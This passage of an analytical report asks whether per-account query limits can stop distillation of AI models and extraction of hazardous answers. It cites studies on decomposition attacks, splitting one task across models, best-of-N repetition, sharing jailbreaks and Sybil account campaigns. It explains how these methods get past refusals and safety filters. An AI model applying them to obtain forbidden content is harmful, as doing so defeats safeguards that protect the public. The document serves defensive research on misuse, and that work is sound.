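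The running total also resets with each new account. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested charging for each query separately to prevent this, but left the idea to future work. Their method of setting charges would be hard to use for a large language model because few providers could afford to train dozens of versions of one.

Many websites now use similar puzzles to keep out the automated programs that collect text for AI companies. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, examined a popular free tool that asks each visitor's computer for about 65,000 attempts and then grants access for a week. A small, free cloud machine could make about two million attempts a second. At that rate, it would take about six minutes to get a week's access to all 11,508 websites that Ormandy estimated were using the tool. Meanwhile, people with slow devices complained about delays. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*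 (2026) is less critical, concluding that puzzles raise the cost of large-scale collection but should supplement stronger checks.

Later designs for protecting models mostly give suspicious users worse answers. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) protects encoders, models that turn an image or text into a long list of numbers for other software to use. Customers with a single task tend to get similar lists, while someone copying the whole encoder needs a wide variety. The provider estimates how much of the range of possible outputs each user has seen and adds noise that grows exponentially with that share. With illustrative settings, a user who has seen 45% of the range gets noise of about 0.07, and one who has seen 90% gets noise of 5. Dubiński and colleagues note that a provider could instead make users pay a fee, do extra computation, wait or reserve disk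 space.

The provider also scrambles the numbers differently for each user, for example by changing their order, so an attacker with multiple accounts has to work out how the lists correspond before combining them. This doesn't harm honest customers, who need only their own lists to be consistent. It wouldn't work for a chatbot, because text is unusable with its words in a random order.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 system adds noise to the scores that a model gives to each possible answer. A suspected user keeps access but has to repeat queries and average the results to recover accurate scores. Cutting the noise's variance to a tenth takes at least ten repetitions. In the illustrative account model, repeating all 100,000 queries ten times would raise the cost from $1,000 to $10,000. But an attacker may not need to repeat them, because the proof covers the scores for a single input, and a student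 model trained on many inputs can average out some of the noise without repetition. Wang and colleagues say the minimum number of queries for extraction is still an open question.

### Time in a safety case

These costs are useful to a provider only if they reduce the risk enough. A provider can use a safety case to argue that they do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following the UK Ministry of Defence, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of serious harm or, if it is, that safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

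*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. The argument covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice might make, and the developer pays a red team, testers who play the attacker, to get answers to them. The developer records how long each tester spends getting past the safeguards.

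Frequent bans would interrupt this test, so the developer lets the testers keep their accounts and adds time to their scores whenever they would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try.

If a novice can use s answers a day, an attempt that needs n answers takes n/s days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes

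n/s + E(n)

where E(n) is the total time spent on evading them. The developer then estimates the expected yearly damage as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce p(t) because people spend some of their time evading them. The developer compares the resulting estimate of damage with the damage it would expect if nobody had access to the model.

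Suppose an attempt needs 180 answers and a novice can use three a day, so it takes 60 days without safeguards. If each answer takes half a day of work on jailbreaks, that adds 90 days. If the novice also loses an account after every 20 answers and needs ten days to replace it, that adds another 90. The attempt now takes 240 days, so anyone who would give up after six months fails.

Clymer and colleagues' example doesn't include a query limit, but a limit could increase E(n) by slowing the search for a jailbreak. In Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks, that search took about a thousand queries when the attacker could see only the answer text.

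In the illustration, a jailbreak that works on almost any question would bring the attempt back down to 60 days. The imaginary developer therefore promises to fix any dangerous weakness, or restrict access to the model, within a month. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice could afford. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after such a jailbreak appeared, which left enough time to respond.

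An attempt that needs only six answers takes two days without safeguards, and a response within a month comes too late. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to justify for harms that take few requests, and they leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem. They also describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

### Attackers who can afford it

Costs that deter a hobbyist may matter little to a government or a large company. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. In the illustrative account model, the accounts needed for ten million queries would cost $100,000,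 a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. The agencies also say distillation cut the companies' spending and development time, so the obstacles evidently didn't cancel out the benefit.

Supporters of limits can answer that limits help with detection as well as deterrence. A company that wants ten million answers has to spread them over thousands of accounts and payments, each of which leaves evidence for investigators. OpenAI says no system can fully prevent misuse in cybersecurity without severely restricting defenders. It therefore combines access controls with monitoring, and considers repeat behavior when deciding how to act against a user. Limits might also be most useful against amateurs, who can't easily replace lost accounts and have the most to gain from a model's advice.

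However, a provider can't treat amateurs and large companies as entirely separate problems. If a company copies a dangerous ability and publishes the weights of its student model, amateurs can use that model without an account. The limits on the original model would then have delayed amateurs only until the company released its copy.

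## How many queries it takes to copy a capability

How long a query cap delays a company copying a model depends on how many answers the company's student model needs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims of model theft: fidelity, where the copy gives nearly the same answer as the original to every possible input, and accuracy, where the copy only has to match the original's performance on some kind of task. A company that wants a hosted model's skill at finding software flaws needs only accuracy on that task. Most of the mathematics concerns fidelity, while most of the experiments concern accuracy.

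### The limit from counting

The counting argument for databases also gives a minimum for models. If the hosted model could be any of M equally likely models, and each answer carries at most b bits, then an exact copy takes at least

log₂ M / b

answers. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits. If a 600-token answer carries at most 10,000 bits, someone who knew nothing about the weights would need at least 12.8 million answers to recover them all.

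The minimum is much lower for someone who starts with a capable model. Suppose an attacker has a million slightly different student models, knows that exactly one has the skill, and uses the hosted model only to find out which. Finding out takes 20 bits of information, which two tokens could carry.

The number of queries needed can also be far above the minimum. Suppose a model behaves differently only when the prompt begins with a secret password of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords, and each wrong guess rules out only one. Identifying the password takes 94 bits, so the counting argument gives a minimum of 94 queries with one-bit answers, but an attacker who can only guess needs about 10²⁸ on average. Each extra letter multiplies that number by 26. No general method can therefore copy every model exactly with a reasonable number of queries. This does little to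 protect a provider, because a copy that lacks the password would still match the original in ordinary use.

### Patterns that make models easier to copy

Real language models may be easier to copy than the worst case because their answers follow patterns. A model's answers can be laid out in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each cell holds the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that continuation after that beginning. The table has rank d if every other row can be computed by adding or subtracting multiples of the same d rows. For example, if the third row equals twice the first minus the second, a copier who has measured the first two doesn't need to measure the third.

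Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured parts of this table for several open models with up to 7 billion weights, using up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations. Low-rank tables approximated the measured parts, and the pattern stayed the same as the parts grew larger, which suggests that it extends to the whole table. An untrained model showed no such structure.

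Golowich, Liu and Shetty proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) that a copier can exploit this pattern. The copier picks some beginnings as the basic rows, uses them to predict how the hosted model will continue fresh samples of text, and checks the predictions against the model's real probabilities. When a prediction fails, the copier adds the continuation that exposed the mistake to a list of tests and starts again. Each failure reveals something the earlier tests could not detect. A table of rank d allows only about d such failures at each position in the text, so they eventually stop.

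The number of queries in the proof grows as a power of the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. That is far slower than the growth in the password example, but the powers are large. The number grows with the thirteenth power of the length, which alone is a factor of 10²⁶ for texts of 100 tokens. This is an upper limit, and a practical method might need far fewer queries. A simplified version of the method, run on a tiny model with 8 million weights, learned to produce readable but odd children's stories.

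The theorem also assumes a much closer fit than the researchers observed. For every tenfold increase in rank, the error the theorem allows shrinks by a factor of about 3 billion, but the measured error shrank by only about a fifth. Halving the measured error would take a rank about 1,000 times higher. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) had earlier presented an efficient method for copying models whose probabilities, rather than their logarithms, have low rank. Such models are too simple to write meaningful text.

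The copier also needs the probability of every possible next token after any text the copier chooses. Researchers don't yet know whether sampled text is enough in general, and just collecting the model's output can fail even at rank 2. Suppose a model takes 100 zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd, with occasional random errors. A copier who chooses the inputs can find those positions by flipping one digit at a time and checking whether the answer usually changes. If the copier sees answers only for random inputs, a few hundred may contain enough information, but computer scientists know of no fast way to work out the positions from them. In that case the difficulty of the computation protects the secret, and a cap on queries adds little.

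A copy that meets the theorem's standard might still lack the dangerous ability. The theorem guarantees that the copy produces nearly the same distribution of texts as the original. If one text in a million concerns cyberattacks, a copy that gets all of those wrong can still be within one part in a million of the original. Someone who wants to copy a rare skill has to aim queries at it, and the theorem doesn't give the number of queries needed.

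### Recovering the weights

In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that customers of online prediction services could directly recover the weights of simple models. A model that scores loan applicants using a weighted sum of 100 facts plus a constant has 101 unknown numbers. If the service returns precise scores, 101 suitable queries give enough equations to solve for all of them.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two language models the company was selling. The last layer turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In OpenAI's model ada, 1,024 internal numbers determined about 50,000 scores, so after an attacker has collected slightly more than 1,024 full lists of scores from different prompts, every new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can infer the layer's width from the point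 at which this happens, and its weights, up to a change of coordinates, from the lists themselves.

The attack on ada cost $4, and the one on a larger model, babbage, cost $12. A spending cap would have had no effect on the $4 attack. Both attacks needed a huge number of queries because the interface revealed only four useful scores at a time. One full list of scores took about 12,500 queries, so 1,024 lists took about 13 million. Under a limit of 100 queries a day, that would have taken more than 350 years. At 4,000 queries a minute, it would take just over two days.

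After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The attack relied on two features, one that let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and another that displayed probabilities. Banning their combined use makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered, and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. Training a student model on the hosted model's answers is a better way to copy a working skill.

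### A thousand examples

Distillation can work with few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Before training, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. After 26 minutes of training on 16 processors, it solved 15, and it solved 17 when the researchers also made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples solved about 22.

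However, a cap of 1,000 queries would have prevented this, because the researchers collected answers to about 59,000 questions before selecting 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. When they picked 1,000 at random instead, the student solved 11 problems. When they trained it on all 59,000, it solved 16, too close to the 15 it solved with the selected questions to count as a real difference on such a short test.

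An attacker could do much of the selection before querying the teacher. One filter, which doesn't require the teacher's answers, removed questions that the student or a smaller model could already solve. Together with formatting checks, it cut the pool to about 24,500 questions. The last step needed the teacher because it favored questions with long reasoning traces. At 100 queries a day, 24,500 questions would take about eight months, compared with nearly 20 months for the full pool and ten days for a random thousand. The finished set of 1,000 is now public, so anyone can repeat the training without querying Gemini.

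Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student's original training on trillions of tokens already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the examples only activated an ability it had. They didn't test this directly, but it fits with an automated grader judging only 54% of the 1,000 solutions correct. The student seems to have learned how to work through a problem, which a wrong solution can also demonstrate. The examples included Gemini's full reasoning traces, which providers now usually hide.

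This explanation fits the counting argument, since a student that already has most of an ability needs few bits from its teacher. But a thousand examples can't teach a student a large body of facts it has never seen, so an ability that depends on such facts should take many more.

### When more examples help

Experiments disagree about how much larger training sets help. In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), students trained on 15,000 examples did worse than students trained on 1,000 from the same source, with best scores of 67% and 77% respectively on the 2024 AIME. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that performance kept improving up to 500,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off. Its tests covered general science as well as mathematics, and broad knowledge may take more examples to transfer than a style of reasoning.

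*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) trained four successive students, each with about 7 billion weights, on 17,000, 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples. They scored 13%, 25%, 39% and 53%, respectively, on the 2025 AIME. The last step added only a fifth more examples but raised the score by almost 15 percentage points, so much of that gain must have come from better questions and a better choice of teacher.

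In experiments by Guha and colleagues, the best teacher was QwQ-32B, which produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on the same tests. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which a teacher can become so capable that a small student imitates it less well and ends up worse. A provider that capped queries only to its most powerful model might therefore leave a better teacher unprotected.

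For skills that involve acting on a computer, the number of examples understates the number of queries. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records of another model carrying out tasks such as repairing software. The average score on seven tests rose from 23% to 45% and was still rising at the largest dataset size. Each record contains many turns, and in each turn the model issues a command and reads the result. If each turn is a query and a record has 20 turns, 100,000 records take 2 million queries. Records with more turns also made better training material, so the most useful examples use up a query budget fastest.

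The choice of tasks mattered a great deal. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks by training a smaller student model on 10,000 records from each. On a test of software repair, the student scored 32% with the best-ranked source and 0% with the worst. An attacker who chooses tasks well can get more from 10,000 records than a careless one gets from many times that number, so it is hard for a provider to set a safe cap based on any one experiment.

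Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns of 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges, which are closer in scale to these larger experiments than to a set of 1,000. Companies that want a broad improvement evidently find it worth collecting far more than the minimum.

### From harmless answers to dangerous tasks

Skill at mathematics or software repair isn't a direct measure of danger. Kaunismaa and colleagues came closer with their chemical weapons tasks, on which 5,000 harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed about 39% of the gap between student and teacher. They calculated that share as

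(student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If the student scores 1 before training and 1.8 afterwards, and the teacher scores 3, the student has closed 40% of the gap. Collecting the 5,000 answers would take one account 50 days at 100 queries a day.

They also varied the number of examples from 500 to 10,000. On some of the eight tasks the student stopped improving after 500 examples, while on others it was still improving at 10,000. A cap of 1,000 queries would therefore come too late to limit learning on the first kind of task, but might prevent part of the gain on the second.

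The same number of answers closed more of the gap when the student or teacher was stronger. Training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers closed 25% of the gap for a student with 8 billion weights and 39% for one with 70 billion. When the researchers used the newer Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, the larger student closed 71%. They still measured the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance, not the new teacher's. In these experiments, unlike those of Guha and colleagues, each newer model in a family made a better teacher.

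Safeguards on the content of answers reduced the gain but didn't remove it. In a separate comparison, a student trained on answers about chemical weapons closed 51% of the gap, and one trained on harmless chemistry closed 34%, so refusing the dangerous questions cut the gain by about a third. The demonstration system refused almost all direct requests about making chemicals, but the researchers collected 4,035 answers from it by asking about less suspicious subjects. Training on those answers closed 49% of the gap, about as much as training on a set of harmless answers from a model without the filters.

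### Measuring danger against the number of queries

To base a query cap on evidence, a provider would need curves showing how much dangerous ability a student model gains from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or a million queries to a current model. Kaunismaa and colleagues' curve covers only part of that range, uses models that are now old, and relies on an AI model's ratings of written instructions. Cyberattack skills may be easier to measure, because testers can check whether the student model breaks into a test network.

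Testers would have to count every query, including those whose answers they throw away. By that standard, the s1 result would count as 59,000 queries rather than 1,000. Testers would also need to choose their questions as skillfully as a real attacker and train a comparison student without the hosted model, so that the curve shows only what the queries added.

If a student model gained little from 10,000 queries but much more from a million, a lifetime cap of 10,000 per customer could limit copying, provided that attackers couldn't combine accounts. But an honest customer sending 100 queries a day would reach that cap in just over three months. If most of the gain came from the first 500 queries, as on some of the chemistry tasks, a cap low enough to prevent that gain would cut off the same customer within a week. Researchers would have to redraw the curves whenever a better open-weight model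 appeared, because a student model that starts out more capable may need fewer answers to become equally dangerous.

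## How many queries it takes to get one hazardous answer

Someone who wants a single dangerous fact from a model that refuses to give it can split the question into parts, repeat it in the hope that the model eventually answers, or look for a jailbreak. Splitting the question usually takes only a few queries, while the other two methods can take thousands.

### Six questions instead of one

In the decomposition attack that Glukhov and colleagues tested in 2024, a small model queries a larger one that has safeguards. The small model takes the forbidden question and writes three narrower questions that might help to answer it. It sends them to the larger model, records the useful part of each reply, and uses these notes to write three more questions. After six queries, it answers the original question from its notes.

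The forbidden questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues kept only questions that a safety filter classed as unsafe, which left 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The same filter checked every input to and output from the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, so an attacker couldn't ask the original question directly. For comparison, the researchers adapted PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that keeps rewriting a prompt until the target complies.

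They measured leakage by how much more confident the attacking model became in the correct answer, and counted how many times the filter flagged something during an attack.

| Method | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
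| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

On this scale, going from a blind guess among four options to certainty scores 2 with a base-2 logarithm, or about 1.4 with a natural logarithm. Glukhov and colleagues don't state which they used, but 0.95 is a large gain either way.

Decomposition leaked more information than PAIR in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). It also set off the filter less often, raising only about three flags per hundred attacks on biology questions when Llama was the attacker. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because it needs a single prompt that both gets past the filter and draws a clear answer, while an attacker using decomposition can learn something from every reply.

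The test was easier than a real attempt because the attacking model chose from a list that included the correct answer, and someone planning an attack has no such list. A correct choice shows only that the attacker has one fact, which is seldom enough to cause harm. The target was an open-weight model, so it only stands in for a hosted one.

### Two models that are safe separately

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) used a similar division of labor to produce harmful code in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The strong models, such as Claude 3 Opus, could write good programs but refused malicious requests, while the weak models usually complied but often lacked the skill.

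One experiment combined two models to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Opus wrote a secure version of each program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and Llama 2 70B then added it. Together they succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks, while neither model alone succeeded on more than about 3%. Each success took one query to Opus, and nothing in that query warranted a refusal.

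In a second test, the weak model generated three harmless programming problems related to a hacking task, and Opus solved them. The weak model then used the solutions as examples. With Mixtral 8x7B as the weak model, the success rate was 22%, compared with 11% for Mixtral alone and less than 2% for Opus alone.

The gain from the strong model depends on what the weak one can already do. Mixtral succeeded on 25% of the security-flaw tasks alone and on 31% with help from Opus, a much smaller improvement than Llama's. Claude wrote the tasks and GPT-4 graded the programs, so the success rates are rough. The experiment still shows that one to three queries can be enough for a model to contribute to misuse, even if none of its answers is harmful.

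### Newer models

Newer models refuse dangerous questions more reliably, but decomposition still works on them. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that Claude models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Each attack could use up to twelve queries to the target model per question.

GPT-5 gave the correct answer to 1.3% of the questions when asked directly. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to between 45% and 51%, depending on the version. If guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, a score of 51% means the attacker knew the answer to about a third of them and guessed the rest.

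Splitting a question into narrower ones worked because GPT-5 answered 48% of them. Splitting didn't help when the model would answer the original question directly, and on harmless questions it gave worse results than asking outright.

Decomposition didn't beat jailbreaks on every model. The best jailbreak did slightly better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attack was limited to twelve queries per question, so a cap of 100 queries a day would have allowed attacks on eight questions a day with any of the methods. Brown and colleagues used the answers that three strong models agreed on as their answer key, so the key may include some mistakes.

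Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, built 91 tasks that models refuse to do and whose results a program can check, instead of using multiple-choice questions. The tasks need 365 separate pieces of work in total, about four each. Other customers ask for the same pieces for innocent reasons, and Sun and colleagues collected more than 11,000 such requests.

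A provider that blocks some of the pieces raises the number of queries needed, because the attacker has to try again. But attackers can also learn from which requests get through. In one comparison, attackers who did so had a success rate of 99%, compared with 47% for those who kept to a fixed plan.

### Asking the same question again

Models choose their words partly at random, so one that refuses a question today may answer it tomorrow. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

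1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model answers a forbidden question one time in 100. Someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer, and asking 299 times raises that to 95%. With a limit of 100 queries a day, that takes three days. If the model answers only one time in 10,000, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 queries, or 300 days. A query limit is therefore more effective when the model answers forbidden questions less often.

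Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this formula on jailbreak attempts for 159 harmful requests and found that it fit individual requests well. For most models, the average success rate across all the requests rose much more slowly, because some requests were far harder than others.

For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of answering each question in one half of a set, and a 0.1% chance for each question in the other half. The average is about 5%, for which the formula predicts success on more than 99% of questions after 100 attempts. The real figure is about 55%, because the model will have answered nearly all the easy questions but fewer than a tenth of the hard ones. After 1,000 attempts, the figure is still only 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a particular spread of difficulty makes the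 average success rate follow a power law, in which the shortfall from 100% shrinks by a similar factor each time the number of attempts doubles. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the power law is exact, based on tests of small open-weight models.

A provider that tests each question only a few times can make the opposite mistake and underestimate the risk. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured success rates over 100 attempts and used the formula to predict the results of 1,000. The predictions were off by an average of 12 percentage points, and the errors were underestimates. If all 100 attempts at a question fail, its estimated p is zero, so the formula predicts that every later attempt will fail too. Allowing for a spread of small probabilities cut the average error to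 less than 2 points. In three of the combinations of attack and model they tested, getting a harmful reply to 95% of the questions took 223, 320 and 484 attempts per question.

Those attempts used jailbreak methods, but plain repetition can also work. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each with identical wording. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. With random sampling and 10,000 attempts per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

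The Olmo result is fairly encouraging for query budgets. For 82% of the questions, 10,000 attempts produced nothing harmful, which suggests that the chance per attempt is below about 3 in 10,000 for most of those questions. A person limited to 100 queries a day would need 100 days to make 10,000 attempts.

These counts may also overstate the danger. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with 10,000 answers per question, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions. The person asking must also judge the answers, and although it is easy to throw out thousands of refusals, it is much harder to tell which of the remaining answers are correct.

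### Finding a jailbreak and reusing it

An attacker can do better by trying many wordings of a question than by repeating the same one. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the attacker is looking for the rare wording that often produces one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how such a search improves with size. They generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and estimated how likely each request was to succeed. Much of the risk came from the few most effective requests, and the success rate of the best one grew predictably with the number of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. For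 most tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than whether the instructions would be useful.

Suppose the best of 90,000 wordings works one time in five. Finding it takes at least 90,000 queries, but anyone who has a copy needs only 14 to have a 95% chance of an answer. In general, if a search takes S queries, each later answer takes r queries, and people use the jailbreak for m answers altogether, the average cost of an answer is

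S/m + r

Suppose S is 1,000, roughly the number of queries a search took in Kaneko and Baldwin's text-only experiments, and r is 1. A person who wants one answer then has to send 1,001 queries. If 500 people share the result of the search and each gets 20 answers, the average falls to 1.1 queries per answer. A lifetime cap of 100 queries would stop the person searching alone, but it wouldn't affect any of the 500 if someone else had done the search.

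Attackers can also automate searches against the classifiers that guard deployed models, so a long search need not take much of anyone's time.

A jailbreak is less useful if it works on only one question. Kaneko and Baldwin ran a separate search for each harmful request, so their figure measures how many queries one success takes, not whether the successful prompt would work on other requests. If every question needed its own search, 20 answers would take about 20,000 queries, and sharing a jailbreak would help only people with the same question. Providers can also fix a jailbreak once they discover it, and attackers then have to search again. Query limits therefore work best when jailbreaks are narrow and providers fix them quickly.

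### Projects that need many answers

The best argument for budgets on hazardous knowledge is that most ways of causing serious harm require more than one fact. Redwood Research's proposal for preventing biological misuse assumes that an amateur would need at least hundreds of queries. Someone who could get any single answer in six queries might still run out of budget before finishing a project.

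Unreliable answers strengthen this argument. With decomposition, attackers got at most 51% of Brown and colleagues' questions right on GPT-5. If a project needed ten answers and each had a 51% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be about 0.1%. Even at 95% reliability per answer, it would be about 60%. Attackers would need more queries to check answers, ask follow-up questions and find out why something failed.

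A long project also gives the provider more chances to notice it. At the rates Glukhov and colleagues measured, splitting 50 biology questions would take 300 queries and set off the filter between one and two times with Llama as the attacker, or about 17 times with Mistral. These flags would be useful only if the provider could distinguish them from false alarms triggered by honest users.

But a user allowed 100 queries a day can make 300 in three days. To stop the project, the provider would need a much lower cap, or one that never reset, and either would cut off many ordinary customers. It could instead cap only questions on a sensitive subject such as virology. Most customers would never notice a limit of 100 virology questions a year. Decomposition weakens this kind of cap too, since some of the narrower questions may look like ordinary chemistry or statistics and not count towards it.

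A person may also need far fewer answers from the hosted model than the project has steps. Textbooks and open-weight models can supply the easy steps, leaving only the hard ones for the hosted model. As open-weight models improve, fewer hard steps will remain. An expert who lacks one step may already need only a handful of queries. When a hosted model carries out a task by itself as an agent, one request can cover hundreds of steps, so a cap would have to count tokens or actions rather than requests.

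Records of how people use models give only a rough idea of how many answers they need. Novices in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' laboratory trial averaged 23 prompts a day, which would come to about 2,100 over a three-month project. But they had no reason to limit their prompts, so they might have managed with far fewer. They might also have needed more, since few of them completed the core tasks.

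A trial could measure the effect of a query cap directly. Researchers could give novices a harmless project that requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one, and randomly assign each person a budget of 10, 100, 1,000 or unlimited queries to a current model. The model would refuse key questions, as it would in a real attempt. Some participants would get training in decomposition or a working jailbreak, because real attackers can learn from others. The researchers would count every query, including failed attempts, and test whether the finished work was correct.

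If people with 100 queries did as well as those with no limit, a budget that ordinary customers could tolerate would do little to protect hazardous knowledge. If the success rate kept rising as people used thousands of queries, a lifetime cap on sensitive subjects could prevent some attempts, as long as people couldn't get around it with extra accounts. The trial would have to be large, because few novices finish such projects. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 15%.

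## Whether queries can be charged to the right person

A customer who has a lifetime budget of 100 queries and needs 300 can open three accounts. In general, N accounts with a budget of B queries each allow

N × B

queries. A provider that doesn't know the accounts belong together sees only N customers who kept within their limits. Computer scientists call these Sybil accounts, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Real people with one account each can do the same thing by pooling their answers.

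The provider can allow for someone having N accounts by lowering B, the query budget for each account, as long as N is small. To limit a person to 10,000 answers in total, it would set B at 1,000 if they had ten accounts, but below half a query if they had 24,000.

Extra accounts matter less to someone who wants a single hazardous answer, because six queries fit into almost any budget. But extra accounts can still hide the connection between the parts of a split question. The forbidden tasks that Sun and colleagues built took about four pieces of work each, so four accounts could each request one harmless-looking piece.

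### Choosing whom to charge

A provider could check passports and set a query budget for each person rather than each account. That makes extra budgets harder to get, but people can lend or sell their identities, and a company can ask its employees to sign up. With a budget of 10,000 queries per person, a company with 1,000 employees could collect 10 million answers without using false documents.

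Charging the whole organisation would prevent this if the provider knew who worked for whom. But a hospital whose 1,000 staff share 10,000 queries has only ten per person, and one careless employee can use up the whole budget. A company can also set up subsidiaries that look like separate customers.

A global budget counts everyone's queries together, so an attacker gains nothing by opening extra accounts or pooling answers. But honest customers also use up the budget. Ten million customers asking ten questions a day each would exhaust a budget of 10,000 queries in about nine seconds.

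The provider could apply the global budget only to a sensitive subject and allow, for example, 10,000 answers a year about virology. Someone with 100 accounts could then use up the year's supply in a day by sending 100 queries from each, and every virologist would lose access. The budget would also be large enough for more than 1,600 decomposition attacks of six queries each.

Operators of private databases face the same choice between a shared budget that one analyst can exhaust and separate budgets that analysts can combine. A provider of AI models can instead use the shared total only as an alarm. If questions about virology rise sharply across all accounts, the provider's staff can look for accounts run by the same person or group without cutting off anyone's access in the meantime.

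### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, mainly in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). By Anthropic's count, the companies made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. DeepSeek made more than 150,000 of these exchanges, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and MiniMax more than 13 million.

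Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary customer asking 20 questions a day would reach in less than five weeks. Under a limit of 100 queries a day per account, the 24,000 accounts could have sent all 16 million within a week. A lifetime cap of 100 per account would have cut the total to 2.4 million, still twice the size of the largest training set in Guha and colleagues' experiments.

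Average use per account also differed between the companies. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, compared with fewer than 600 for the accounts of the other two companies. A lifetime cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have obstructed Moonshot, at least until it got more accounts.

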